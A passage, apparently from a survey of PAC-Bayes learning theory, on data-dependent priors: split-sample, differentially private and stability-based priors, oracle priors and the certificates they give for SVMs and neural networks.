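With only one prior length, the split usually made the bound worse. Ambroladze and colleagues tried five sizes of S1, from 10% to 50% of the training set, on each data set, and only one of the 20 combinations improved on the origin, by a tenth of a point. If the single length was 1, the bottom of their range, then even a prior in exactly the right direction would reduce the KL term for μ = 10 only from 50 to 40.5 nats, which can't make up for losing half the data. With ten lengths, 19 of the 20 combinations improved on the origin. Using 100 or 500 lengths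 didn't improve the best results further.

The ordinary support vector machine can err up to twice as often as the randomised one, so the bound on its error is 22% on Ringnorm, where its test error was 2.6%, and 61% on the breast cancer data, which is worse than guessing. Ten-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on nine tenths of the data and checks on the rest, was better than the split-sample bound for choosing a model. On image segmentation, it selected classifiers with a test error of 2.4%, compared with 5.6% for the bound, but it required about five times as much training.

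The 2012 experiments used five data sets, ten lengths and an even split, with δ = 0.01, and included two new methods. The *expectation prior* is distribution-dependent and needs no split. Its centre lies along the true average of the feature vectors, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1. This average is unknown, but the sample average is close to it, and Parrado-Hernández and colleagues increase the distance in the KL term to allow for the difference. The *prior SVM* keeps the split but penalises distance from the prior's centre instead of from the origin during training, so the posterior stays close to the prior unless moving away fits S2 sufficiently better.

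| Data set (examples) | Prior at origin | Split | Expectation prior | Split with prior SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (5,620) | 14.8% | 8.8% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| Waveform (5,000) | 19.0% | 15.1% | 13.3% | 12.8% |
| Pima diabetes (768) | 39.0% | 41.1% | 35.2% | 38.6% |
| Ringnorm (7,400) | 19.8% | 11.0% | 19.4% | 4.6% |
| Spam (4,601) | 23.0% | 17.1% | 22.1% | 13.7% |

The split failed on Pima, the smallest set. Its training portion has 614 examples, so using half to learn the prior leaves 307 for the bound. The logarithmic terms, including ln 10 for the choice of length, contribute 0.041 to the complexity term, compared with 0.018 without a split. On Ringnorm, the same terms rise only from 0.002 to 0.005. The expectation prior did best on Pima because it keeps all 614 examples in the bound, and it also beat the ordinary split on Waveform.

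Parrado-Hernández and colleagues concluded that examples tighten the bound more when used to learn the prior than when counted in the bound's denominator. Their results support this for four of the five data sets, but the gain also depends on using the prior in training. On the handwritten digits, splitting the data lowered the bound by 6 percentage points, and the prior SVM lowered it by another 5. The prior SVM's bound was 3.7%, and its test error was 1.0%. Ambroladze and colleagues had found that using about half the data for the prior worked well, but the best share can be different for neural networks.

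### How information leaks across the split

The split works only if the prior is independent of S2, as Clerico, Deligiannidis and Doucet (2022) note in *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes*. Training the prior only on S1 doesn't guarantee this, because the prior can still depend on S2 in other ways.

Duplicates shared between S1 and S2 can make the bound invalid. Suppose a data set lists every record twice, and the split puts one copy in S1 and the other in S2. A table that memorises 500 coin-flip labels in S1 then makes no errors on S2, and the formula gives a certificate of 1.35% for a predictor with a risk of 50%. Near-copies, such as neighbouring video frames or several scans of one patient, cause a milder form of the same problem. Repeats that arise by chance from independent draws are harmless, since the proof already allows for them. Keeping all of a patient's scans on one side of the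 split stops information about S2 from leaking into the prior, but the scans within S2 still depend on one another, so they should not count as separate points in the bound.

Many pipelines rescale the inputs, select features or compress the data before splitting the sample. If these steps use all of S, the predictors on which the prior is defined depend on S2. Rescaling by an overall mean probably has a tiny effect, while selecting features by how well they match the labels can have a serious one, but the theorem covers neither case. Fitting every such step on S1 and applying it unchanged to S2 avoids the problem.

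Parrado-Hernández and colleagues warn that one can't optimise which examples go into S1, the part of the sample used to learn the prior. Moving the hard examples there would take their errors out of the empirical risk. Someone who draws 100 splits in advance and reports the best certificate needs to add ln 100, about 4.6 nats, to the KL divergence in the bound.

Hyperparameters are settings such as a learning rate, a stopping time or the width of a kernel, the function that defines a support vector machine's features. We can freely use S2 to tune settings that affect only the posterior, because the bound holds for every Q. If a setting affects the prior, tuning it on S2 requires adding a union-bound term for the choice.

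In the 2006 experiments, Ambroladze and colleagues tried 225 pairs of settings for each division of the data and kept the pair with the smallest bound. The pair determined both the prior and the posterior, but the stated formula corrects only for the choice of the prior's length, with a ln J term. Correcting for the choice of pair would add another ln 225, or 5.4 nats. On Ringnorm, with 2,960 points in S2, this adds 0.002 to the complexity term and changes little. On the breast cancer data, with about 228 points, it adds 0.024, which would raise the certificate of 30.6% by at least 1.6 percentage points, more than half of its apparent gain over the prior at the origin. The bound for the prior at the origin would also need a correction for the choice among 15 kernel widths, but this adds only 0.006.

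## Priors learned on the same data by a private or stable algorithm (2018–2026)

Splitting the sample keeps the bound valid because the prior does not depend on S2, but the empirical risk then leaves out the points in S1. A *same-data prior* avoids this loss because it is learned from the same n points used in the empirical risk. The bound then includes an extra term for the information the prior contains about those points.

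The starting point is an inequality that Rivasplata and colleagues proved for priors computed from the sample in any way at all. Write P_S for such a prior. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior Q satisfies

kl( r(Q) || R(Q) ) ≤ [ KL(Q||P_S) + ln(ξ/δ) ] / n,

where ξ is the exponential moment, now with the predictors for each sample S drawn from P_S. The only change from the classical theorem is that ξ replaces 2√n, its limit for a prior fixed in advance. For the lookup table that memorises coin flips, ln ξ is n ln 2, which correctly raises the limit on the risk to about ½. The usual assumptions of bounded losses and independent data points matter only for limiting ξ.

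Since ξ depends on the unknown data distribution, a certificate requires a training method that, for every distribution, keeps ξ small or allows a substitute for it. Methods whose output depends only slightly on each data point have this property, and differential privacy is one way to make "slightly" precise.

### Differential privacy and max-information

Computer scientists introduced *differential privacy* in 2006 as a way to publish results computed from personal records without exposing any one person's record. A randomised algorithm A is ε-differentially private if, for any two samples S and S* that differ in one data point and any set B of outputs,

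Pr[ A(S) in B ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[ A(S*) in B ].

With ε = 0.1, replacing one data point can raise the probability of an outcome by at most 10.5%. The memorising table doesn't satisfy the condition for any finite ε, because changing one label always changes the table.

Drawing a single predictor from a Gibbs posterior is differentially private. If losses lie between 0 and 1, replacing one data point changes each predictor's empirical risk r by at most 1/n. This changes each weight exp(−βr) by a factor of at most e^(β/n), and the normalizing constant by at most the same factor, so ε is 2β/n. A small β gives strong privacy, but the predictor then learns little from the data.

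Privacy gives a crude bound. Replacing all n points, one after another, changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^(nε). A private output is therefore at most e^(nε) times more likely on the actual sample than on an unrelated one, and a penalty of nε nats accounts for the difference. At n = 60,000 and ε = 0.1, the penalty is 6,000 nats, which is too large to be useful.

*Max-information* gives a smaller penalty by ignoring rare cases. Let S′ be a fresh sample, independent of both S and the output A(S). The max-information with slack η is the smallest k such that every event E satisfies

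Pr[ (S, A(S)) in E ] ≤ e^k · Pr[ (S′, A(S)) in E ] + η.

Anything that rarely happens when the output and the sample are unrelated is then also fairly rare when the output comes from the sample.

For example, suppose an algorithm publishes 1,000 fair coin flips, but first reverses each one with probability 47.5%. This is private with ε = 0.1, since 52.5/47.5 is about e^0.1. Each published flip that matches the true one multiplies the likelihood of the true list, relative to an unrelated list, by about 1.05, and each mismatch multiplies it by about 0.95. If all 1,000 flips matched, the logarithm of the product of these factors would be 49 nats. On average only 525 match, so the logarithm averages 1.25 nats, with a standard deviation of 1.6. Because the matches and mismatches nearly cancel, the max-information grows like nε² plus a fluctuation of order ε√n, instead of like nε.

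Dwork and colleagues proved in 2015 that an ε-private algorithm run on n independent data points has an η-approximate max-information of at most nε²/2 + ε√(n ln(2/η)/2).

### The 2018 theorem

Dziugaite and Roy (2018), in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, turned this result into a PAC-Bayes bound. If an ε-private algorithm chooses the prior P_S, then with probability at least 1 − δ every posterior Q satisfies

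kl( r(Q) || R(Q) ) ≤ [ KL(Q||P_S) + ln(4√n/δ) + nε²/2 + ε√(n ln(4/δ)/2) ] / n.

The proof transfers the whole classical theorem to the new prior without bounding ξ. A sample is bad for a prior if the classical bound, with failure probability δ′, fails for some posterior. A fresh sample S′ is independent of P_S, so it is bad for P_S with probability at most δ′. By the definition of max-information, the actual sample S is bad for P_S with probability at most e^k·δ′ + η, which equals δ when η = δ/2 and δ′ = e^(−k)·δ/2. The classical bound contains ln(1/δ′), so the factor e^(−k) adds k nats to that term.

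The table gives the penalties for n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05. The certificates are for a classifier with a training error of 2% and a KL term of 200 nats. A fixed prior with the same KL term would give a certificate of 3.4%.

| ε | Crude penalty, nε (nats) | Max-information penalty (nats) | Certificate with max-information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 600 | 7 | 3.4% |
| 0.1 | 6,000 | 336 | 4.5% |
| 1 | 60,000 | 30,400 | 45.3% |

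At ε = 0.01, using all the data for the prior adds almost no penalty, but the prior can contain very little information about them. At ε = 1, the penalty alone is half the sample size. Dziugaite and Roy note that the best ε is often much less than 1, and that such strong privacy can be hard to achieve.

The earlier classifier, trained on 10,000 points, had a training error of 5%, a KL term of 200 nats and a certificate of 10.7%. A private prior with ε = 0.1 adds a penalty of 65 nats, so it helps only if it lowers the KL term below about 135 nats. If the private prior is 5 standard deviations from the final weights, the certificate is 8.4%, compared with 7.2% for a split-sample prior at the same distance. It is also harder to get a private prior that close, because its training must include enough noise to hide each data point's influence.

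The theorem requires the algorithm to choose the prior privately. For a Gaussian prior, this means the algorithm must select the centre privately. Privacy of a single predictor drawn from the prior is a different condition. For example, one draw from a Gibbs posterior computed by formula from the sample reveals little about the sample, but the full distribution can reveal a great deal. Rivasplata and colleagues restate the 2018 theorem with the condition on draws, but the proof uses the max-information of the prior itself. The crude penalty nε works for private draws because it limits ξ directly.

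### An approximate sampler in the experiments

Sampling exactly from a Gibbs posterior over network weights is intractable, so Dziugaite and Roy used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a form of gradient descent that adds Gaussian noise at every step. Under certain conditions, the distribution of its weights approaches a Gibbs posterior as training continues. A sample from the exact posterior is private with a known ε, but the weights after a finite number of steps may not be private with the same ε.

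They proved a weaker theorem to narrow this gap. The prior's centre need not be private if it is probably close to a centre that is. The KL term then increases by an amount that depends on the distance between the two centres, measured in the prior's standard deviations. Applying the theorem requires a limit on that distance, and they could not measure convergence in practice. No bound fell below the error on held-out data. They interpreted this as a sign that either SGLD had nearly converged or the bounds were loose enough to hide any failure to converge.

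Training had two stages. The first ran SGLD with a low inverse temperature and used the final weights as the centre of a Gaussian prior. The second continued with a higher inverse temperature and a penalty for moving away from that centre. On 50,000 MNIST images, the first stage used an inverse temperature of 1,000 and a training loss bounded between 0 and 4. For the exact sampler, these settings give ε = 0.16 and, at δ = 0.05, a penalty of about 690 nats, which adds 0.014 to the complexity term.

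The comparison was with Lever and colleagues' bound for Gibbs posteriors, which replaces the KL term with a formula in β and n. That formula has to hold for every data distribution, including one with random labels, so it becomes vacuous once β is large enough for a network to memorise random labels, even if the same network generalises well from true ones. A bound that keeps the KL term can be tighter when the data are easy to learn.

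With a second-stage inverse temperature of 3,000, the test error was 12%, the private-prior bound was 21% and the older bound was 26%. At 30,000, the test error fell to 7%, but the private-prior bound rose to 35% and the older bound was vacuous. At 100,000, the test error was 6% and the private-prior bound was 65%.

Much of this looseness probably came from estimating the KL term, which contains the same kind of average over the prior that makes localised bounds hard to compute. Here the average enters with the opposite sign, so estimating it from random draws tends to make the KL term too large instead of too small. Overestimating the KL term is safe for a certificate, but it makes the bound much looser at high inverse temperatures.

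### Several runs on the same data

Anything computed from a private output without using the sample again remains private with the same ε, because any event about the processed output is also an event about the original one. Its max-information can't increase either. One can therefore center a Gaussian on privately trained weights, prune them, or train them further on unrelated data without an additional penalty. But choosing the Gaussian's width from the sample requires a union bound over the candidate widths.

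If a second private run uses both the sample and the first run's output, the pair of outputs is differentially private with parameter ε₁ + ε₂. Replacing one data point changes the probability of the first output by a factor of at most e^ε₁. Given that output, it changes the probability of the second by a factor of at most e^ε₂. The probability of the pair therefore changes by a factor of at most e^(ε₁ + ε₂).

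Since the penalty grows with the square of ε, summing the privacy losses before converting them to max-information can produce a large penalty. Ten successive runs with ε = 0.01 each have a total ε of 0.1, which gives a penalty of 336 nats at n = 60,000. The penalty for one such run is 7 nats, so ten separate penalties would total about 70, but adding them isn't justified because the ε² bound assumes independent data points, and points that were independent beforehand may no longer be so once the first output is known.

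Replacing the sample twice in the proof gives a valid way to add max-information. Suppose the first run has max-information k₁ with slack η₁, and the second has k₂ with slack η₂ for every fixed output of the first. Start with the probability that the actual sample is bad for the final prior. The first replacement makes the sample used by the second run independent of the first output, at the cost of a factor e^k₁ and the slack η₁. The second makes the sample in the bound independent of both outputs. The probability of failure is then at most

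e^(k₁+k₂)·δ′ + e^k₁·η₂ + η₁.

The nats add, but the second slack is multiplied by e^k₁, so it has to be much smaller than the first. A smaller slack increases k₂. Repeating the argument for the ten runs, with each contributing equally to the total slack, gives a penalty of about 158 nats, less than half the 336.

The penalty is much smaller if the runs do not build on one another and the user only picks the best. The bound then includes the max-information of the chosen run only. For 100 private runs, a union bound adds 4.6 nats and slightly increases that max-information, because each run gets a hundredth of the slack.

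### Extending the theorem to noisy gradient descent

Few practical methods satisfy pure ε-privacy. The usual way to train a private network is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). At each step, it computes the gradient for every example in a batch, shortens any gradient that exceeds a set length, and adds Gaussian noise to their sum. The shortening limits how much one example can influence a step, and the noise hides the remaining influence. With Gaussian noise, some very unlikely outputs reveal much more than others, so DP-SGD does not satisfy pure ε-privacy for any finite ε.

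Two weaker definitions allow for this. In (ε, γ)-privacy, the probability of an outcome may exceed the e^ε limit by up to γ. (Most papers write δ for γ, but δ is already the failure probability here.) *Rényi privacy* limits an average of the probability ratio raised to a power α, instead of the ratio's maximum. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ times the largest effect of one data point satisfies Rényi privacy with ε = α/(2σ²) for every α above 1. For a fixed α, these values of ε add across steps, so 100 steps with σ = 1,000 have the same total ε as one step with σ = 100.

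Earlier work had extended the max-information result to (ε, γ)-privacy, but without constants usable in a certificate. *From Privacy to Generalization* (Lampert, Cairney-Leeming and Zakerinia, 2026) gives explicit bounds for both definitions.

For pure privacy, their bound on the max-information is

nε²/8 + ε√(n ln(1/η)/2),

or nε if that is smaller. The leading term is a quarter of the previous one. In the coin-flip example, nε²/8 is 1.25 nats, exactly the average found above, so no general theorem could have a smaller constant for small ε. At n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, the penalties for ε = 0.01, 0.1 and 1 fall from 7, 336 and 30,400 nats to 4, 108 and 7,800. The certificates in the table fall to 3.4%, 3.8% and 18.3%. Ten successive runs with ε = 0.01 now cost 108 nats, even if one simply adds their privacy losses.

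For (ε, γ)-privacy, the slack η must exceed nγ. With 60,000 points and a slack of 0.025, for example, γ must be below about 4 in 10 million. The bound then replaces η with the remaining slack, η₀ = η − nγ, and adds a term proportional to nγ/η₀. If the slack is below nγ, no finite bound is possible. Lampert and colleagues prove this with an algorithm that publishes one randomly chosen data point with probability nγ and nothing otherwise. Each point is exposed with probability γ, so the algorithm is (0, γ)-private. If a data point can take M equally likely values, the max-information is at least ln M plus a constant, which grows without limit as M increases.

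The Rényi version allows any positive slack. It limits the max-information to

v + 2√(v ln(2/η)) + ln(2/η)/(α − 1), where v = (n/8)·( ε + ln(8/η)/(α − 1) )²,

with a simpler alternative, linear in n, for weak privacy. Suppose an algorithm publishes one set of weights computed from 60,000 points, with σ = 100. The best α is then about 340, and the penalty is about 21 nats at a slack of 0.025. A separate theorem that uses the exact shape of Gaussian noise lowers it to about 15.

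They also derived a bound for DP-SGD when each example appears in only one batch. Taking more steps with smaller batches lowers this bound but adds more total noise, which makes the trained network worse. The bounds also apply to momentum and to Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, because both use the data only through the noisy sums.

### The certificates from private training

Lampert and colleagues trained the centre of a Gaussian prior with DP-SGD, then optimised a Gaussian posterior on the same data. They used 60,000 MNIST digits and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. Some runs passed through the data once in fixed batches. Others made up to 20 passes with random batches, which improve privacy because an outsider can't tell whether a given step used a particular image. They used a union bound to account for choosing among up to 100 training settings.

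| Data and network | Prior | Training error | Max-information (nats) | Complexity term | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.2 million parameters | Data-independent | 10.4% | none | 0.136 | 32.5% |
| MNIST, 1.2 million | Private, one pass | 16.3% | 1,381 | 0.034 | 27.3% |
| MNIST, 1.2 million | Private, random batches | 14.4% | 1,224 | 0.025 | 23.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 9,946 parameters | Data-independent | 59.1% | none | 0.051 | 73.8% |
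| CIFAR-10, 9,946 | Private, random batches | 53.4% | 757 | 0.074 | 71.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 5.9 million | Private, random batches | 62.9% | 342 | 0.061 | 78.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 13.2 million | Private, random batches | 64.8% | 757 | 0.029 | 75.7% |

For the two larger CIFAR-10 networks, a data-independent prior gave only vacuous bounds. As far as Lampert and colleagues knew, their bounds were the first non-vacuous ones for networks of this size that applied to the training algorithm as actually run, without compressing the network or splitting the data.

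On MNIST, the best private prior reduced the numerator of the complexity term from about 8,200 nats to 1,500, while the training error rose by 4 percentage points. About four fifths of the remaining 1,500 nats are max-information, so a better posterior could do little to tighten this certificate. Tightening it substantially would require a way to learn the prior that adds less max-information. On the smallest CIFAR-10 network, the private prior increased the complexity term but lowered the training error enough to compensate.

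The certificates are still weak. Guessing among ten classes is wrong 90% of the time, so an error bound of 75.7% guarantees only modest learning. On MNIST, the 23.3% certificate is about eight times the 2.79% that others obtained with a split-sample prior. Lampert and colleagues wanted a guarantee for the entire training process rather than the smallest possible number, and a split-sample bound does not explain why the prior did not overfit its own data.

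Their theorem also allows the posterior to equal the prior, even if both put all their weight on one privately trained network, a case that PAC-Bayes bounds for networks usually exclude. The KL term is then 0, and the certificate applies to an ordinary network that uses the same weights for every prediction. On MNIST this certificate was 24.8%, 1.5 points above the one for the optimised posterior. On CIFAR-10 the certificate for the 13.2-million-parameter network was 84.8%, compared with 75.7% for the optimised posterior.

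A larger sample does not remove the penalty if ε is fixed. The max-information grows in proportion to n, so dividing by n leaves a penalty of about ε²/8 per data point. With a training error of 2% and a negligible KL term, the certificate can't fall below 2.8% at ε = 0.1, or below 17.5% at ε = 1. Lampert and colleagues conclude that, at least by this analysis, stronger privacy is more promising than adding data. The two can be combined, because a larger sample allows more noise without making the network worse. If ε falls in proportion to 1/√n, for instance, the total penalty stays constant and the penalty per data point goes to zero. Lampert and colleagues also caution against using the results as a guide for practitioners, because bounds that hold for every data distribution are often loose.

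### Priors from stable algorithms

Privacy requires the algorithm that chooses the prior to be random, but some training methods are insensitive to individual data points even without added noise. For an algorithm that outputs a weight vector, let c be the greatest distance the output can move when one data point changes. For a support vector machine, c is typically of order 1/n.

In 2018, Rivasplata and others used this property to bound the risk of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ around the trained weights. Their prior was distribution-dependent, with its centre at the average output over all possible samples. Nobody knows this average, but a stable algorithm's output is usually close to it. In the form that Maurer (2024), in *Generalization of Hamiltonian algorithms*, quotes, the KL term is at most

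(nc²/2σ²)·( 1 + √(ln(1/δ)/2) )².

If n = 10,000, c = 0.01σ and δ = 0.05, this is about 2.5 nats. Increasing σ widens the Gaussian, which reduces the KL term but disturbs the trained weights more.

Maurer went further and centred the prior on the actual output, computed from the same sample. His proof limits the exponential moment directly. For each predictor, he considers how the logarithm of its prior density varies from sample to sample. If one data point can change this logarithm only slightly, it stays near its average, and a prior computed from the sample behaves almost like a fixed one. For Gaussian priors with 12nc² ≤ σ² and n above 8, the resulting bound is

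kl( r(Q) || R(Q) ) ≤ [ 2·KL(Q||P_S) + 6V/σ² + ln(2√n) + 2 ln(1/δ) ] / n,

where V is the variance of the trained weights across samples. V is at most nc² and can be much smaller on favourable data, but it depends on the unknown distribution, so a computable certificate has to use nc² or another known limit. The factor of 2 on the KL term is a further cost. With the same n, c and δ as before, the condition holds only if 12nc²/σ² is at most 1, and here it is 12, so σ would have to be about 3.5 times larger.

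The same method applies to Gibbs posteriors. With β = 1,000 and n = 60,000, Maurer bounds the gap between risk and empirical risk by 2.2 percentage points for a single predictor drawn from the posterior, with 95% confidence. An earlier bound by Rivasplata and colleagues, which also controlled the exponential moment of a Gibbs prior, gives 9.1 points for the average over the posterior. However, Maurer's bound on the gap grows like β/n, and he doubts that, without very strong assumptions, his methods can handle β above n, the range in which a Gibbs posterior can fit its training data closely.

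Awasthi, Kale and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Learning Bounds for Sample-Dependent Priors*, also allowed the prior to be a deterministic function of the sample. They measured how many different priors the function can produce when it is applied to every subset of n points from a pool of 2n. The penalty contains the logarithm of the number of distributions needed to approximate all these priors, plus the approximation error. If the function can return only k priors, the logarithm is at most ln k, as it is for a list of k priors fixed in advance.

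If changing one data point changes the logarithm of the prior's density by at most ε, the log densities of priors learned from any two datasets of n points differ by at most nε, so one prior can be used in place of all the others. The resulting bound on the gap between risk and empirical risk is of order √ε, even when the KL term is negligible. A refined analysis replaces ε with ε² under the square root and adds further terms, but it requires every predictor to have a minimum prior weight. Awasthi and colleagues gave no numerical certificates, and the NeurIPS meta-review (2020) listed the lack of experiments as the paper's main weakness.

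These theorems are easiest to use when one can prove that c is small, as for support vector machines. Lampert and colleagues point out that for deep networks, tight limits on the sensitivity of the whole training process are typically unknown. DP-SGD avoids this problem by limiting each example's effect at every step, but it must add noise to turn those separate limits into a guarantee for the final weights.

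## How much of the data the prior should take (2019–2021)

Private and stable algorithms let the prior use every data point, but the tightest certificates for neural networks have come from splitting the sample, which requires choosing how many points to use for the prior. Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds*, studied how good a prior could be if its designer knew the data distribution exactly but had not seen the sample. They found a case where even the best such prior gives a vacuous bound, while a prior that also uses 24 of the 100 data points gives a useful one.

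### The best prior that ignores the sample

Their analysis uses a bound in which the KL term enters linearly. For any number b between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ every posterior Q satisfies

R(Q) ≤ r(Q)/b + [ KL(Q||P) + ln(1/δ) ] / ( 2b(1 − b)n ).

For the earlier classifier, with a training error of 5% on 10,000 points and a KL term of 200 nats, the linear bound with b = 0.7 gives a certificate of 12.0%, compared with 10.7% from the kl form. The linear bound is looser but easier to analyse. Its average over samples depends on the prior only through the average KL term, so the best prior is the one that minimises the average KL term.

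Suppose a training method turns each sample S into a posterior Q_S. The *oracle prior* P* is the average of Q_S over all possible samples. For any other data-free prior P,

average of KL(Q_S||P) = average of KL(Q_S||P*) + KL(P*||P).

The last term is positive unless P equals P*, so P* has the smallest average KL term of any data-free prior. John Langford and Avrim Blum used this argument in 2003 for predictors that make no training errors.

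The average KL term that remains is the *mutual information* between the sample and the trained weights, I(w;S). For a sample S and weights w drawn from Q_S, the ratio Q_S(w)/P*(w) compares the probability of these weights given this sample with their probability averaged over all samples. The average logarithm of this ratio is both the mutual information and the average of KL(Q_S||P*). It measures how much information the weights contain about the sample, and no data-free prior can reduce the average KL term below it.

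The lookup table that memorises 1,000 coin-flip labels and fills every other entry with coin flips shows this limit. Its oracle prior fills the whole table with coin flips, and the mutual information is 693 nats. Knowing the data distribution would not help in designing the prior, because the labels are pure noise.

### When conditioning on data does better

The prior can also depend on S1, which contains m of the n points, if the bound is computed on the rest, S2. The *data-dependent oracle prior* is the average of Q_S over all samples that share this S1. By the same argument, it has the smallest average KL term of any prior learned from S1. That average equals the conditional mutual information I(w;S|S1), the information that the weights contain about the sample beyond what is known from S1.

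Dziugaite and colleagues showed that the data-dependent oracle prior gives a smaller linear bound on average exactly when

I(w;S)/n − I(w;S|S1)/(n − m) > 2(1 − b)·B + ( ln(1/δ)/n ) · m/(n − m).

The left side is the reduction in information per data point used in the bound. B is the average amount by which the empirical risk on S2 exceeds the empirical risk on all of S. It is positive if the posterior fits S1 more closely than S2. The last term arises because the confidence penalty ln(1/δ) is divided among fewer points.

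The condition is easier to interpret when B is 0. Since I(w;S) = I(w;S1) + I(w;S|S1), it then simplifies to

I(w;S1)/m > [ I(w;S) + ln(1/δ) ]/n.

The points in S1 must therefore account for more than their proportional share of the information in the weights. This is the break-even condition for splitting a sample, applied to the best possible priors.

The condition never holds if training treats all points alike. When the points are independent, knowing the earlier ones makes the influence of the next one easier to detect, so each point accounts for at least as much information as the one before. The first m points therefore account for at most a fraction m/n of the total. The same limit holds on average if S1 is chosen at random, even if training gives some points more influence than others. Dziugaite and colleagues write that "not all data are created equal", and conditioning on data can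 beat the oracle prior only if S1 is deliberately chosen to include points with an unusually large influence on the weights.

This is consistent with the support vector machine experiments, where splitting the sample helped even though training treated all points alike. Those experiments compared the learned prior with one centred at the origin, which is usually much worse than the oracle prior. Data can therefore improve a prior by adding information about the distribution, which the oracle prior already contains, and about the noise in this particular sample, which no data-free prior can contain.

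### A classifier that remembers its first examples

Dziugaite and colleagues adapted an example by Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter to show the second effect. Each input has a few coordinates that contain the signal, a fixed vector multiplied by the label of +1 or −1. Another 1,000 coordinates contain only Gaussian noise. The weights of a linear classifier start at zero, and the learning algorithm passes once through 100 points. At step t it adds the t-th input to the weights, multiplied by its label and by a step size of 1/t. It then adds Gaussian noise to the 1,000 weights on the noise coordinates after the pass.

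The signal part of the weights is the same for every sample, because the label is multiplied by itself and cancels, so the oracle prior predicts this part perfectly. The other weights are a sum of the noise in the inputs, and the oracle prior can only centre them at zero. Point t contributes variance proportional to 1/t² to these weights, so the first point accounts for 61% of their variance and the first 24 points for 98%.

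The table shows the average KL term and an upper limit on the average linear bound, with the best b in each case and δ = 0.05.

| Points used for the prior | Points left for the bound | Average KL term (nats) | Average bound, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 49.8 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 99 | 19.9 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 95 | 5.5 | 0.23 |
| 24 | 76 | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.04 | 0.66 |

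The bound in the first row is vacuous, since its average is at least 1.05, yet the classifier errs on at most 2.7% of new points on average. (These figures assume that the added noise has a variance of 1 per weight. The variance of 4 printed in the paper's appendix gives the same results with steps of 2/t instead of the stated 1/t.)

Conditioning the prior on the first point alone makes the bound non-vacuous, because the prior then includes that point's large contribution to the weights. Beyond 24 points, the KL term is so small that using more data for the prior mainly reduces the number of points in the denominator. With a constant step size, every point would have the same influence, and the oracle prior would be at least as good as any prior conditioned on data.

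### Predicting where a network's training will end

Stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, may also depend heavily on the data it processes first. Nobody can compute the oracle prior for it, so Dziugaite and colleagues approximated the prior's centre with a second training run. The *base run* trains on all the data until the training error falls to a chosen level, and the posterior is a Gaussian centred on its final weights. The *prefix run* trains only on the first m points, and its weights become the centre of the prior.

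The two runs start from the same random weights and process the data in the same order, so they are identical until the base run has passed through the first m points. The base run then continues to the remaining data, while the prefix run starts a second pass over the first m points. This *coupling* matters because independent runs can end at very different weights, even on the same dataset. The prefix run stops at the step, chosen from a short list, where its weights are closest to the base run's final weights. That choice uses S2, so the bound includes a small union-bound penalty.

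With Gaussians of a fixed width, the tightness of the bound depends on the squared distance between the two sets of weights, divided by the number of remaining points, n − m.

The experiments also used a *ghost sample*, fresh data from the same distribution, to estimate how close the prior could get. A third run trained on the first m points of the real sample and then on ghost data in place of the rest. Given S1 and the shared random choices, its final weights have the same distribution as the base run's, so they are an unbiased but noisy estimate of the oracle prior's centre. The base run's expected squared distance from these weights is twice its expected squared distance from the true centre.

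Ghost data are useful for studying why a network generalises, but someone who only wants a good certificate would do better to use the extra data to train or test the classifier. Ghost data also mattered less as the prefix grew. Once the prefix contained 40% of the data, the ordinary prefix run came as close to the base run as the ghost run did, both on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images.

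The best bound on MNIST for LeNet-5, a small convolutional network with 431,080 parameters, was about 11%. Wenda Zhou and others had obtained 46% in 2019 by compressing a network. In all three combinations of dataset and network, the best bound used some data for the prior.

Training the base run to a lower error loosened the bound. Dziugaite and colleagues suggest that the extra optimisation moves the weights in ways that can't be predicted from the prefix run, so the KL term increases by more than the training error falls. A practitioner who wants a tight bound may therefore stop training earlier than one who wants an accurate network.

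The tightest bounds came from replacing the base run with training that directly minimised a PAC-Bayes bound. For a fully connected network with two layers of 600 hidden units, a prior centred at the random initial weights gave a test error of 11.6% on MNIST and a bound of 30.3%. Using 70% of the data for the prior reduced the test error to 2.2% and the bound to 3.1%. On CIFAR-10, a 20-layer residual network had a test error of about 20% and a bound of about 23%, compared with a test error of about 16% for ordinary training.

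Across the networks tested, the bound kept falling until the prior used about 90% of the data. For CIFAR-10, this leaves 5,000 images for computing the bound. Even with a KL term of 0, the logarithmic term would raise the bound to 22.3% for an empirical risk of 20%, so a better prior could have tightened the bound only slightly unless it also lowered the error.

### Bounding the difference from a reference predictor

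Learning a predictor on part of the sample can also tighten the bound when the training error is nonzero. In the usual bounds, the gap between risk and empirical risk grows roughly like the square root of the product of the empirical risk and the complexity term. A classifier that misclassifies 20% of noisy data therefore gets a loose bound, even if almost every reasonable classifier makes the same errors.

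In *PAC-Bayes Un-Expected Bernstein Inequality*, Zakaria Mhammedi, Peter Grünwald and Benjamin Guedj addressed this problem with the *excess loss*, the loss of one predictor minus the loss of a reference predictor. The posterior's risk is its average excess loss plus the reference predictor's risk. The reference predictor for each half of the sample comes from the other half, so an ordinary inequality can bound its risk without a KL term. Only the excess loss needs a PAC-Bayes bound, and this loss is 0 wherever both predictors are right or both are wrong.

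With P₁ and P₂ as the priors learned on each half for use on the other, the bound is

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + g(s)·V + [ KL(Q||P₁) + KL(Q||P₂) + 2 ln(k/δ) ]/(sn) + g(t)·V′ + ln(k/δ)/(tn),

where g(s) = (−ln(1 − s) − s)/s, which is about s/2 for small s. The user may choose s and t after seeing the data, from the list ½, ¼, …, 2^−k. For classification, V is the average share of points on which exactly one of the posterior's predictor and the reference predictor errs, and V′ is the reference predictors' error rate on the halves they did not train on.

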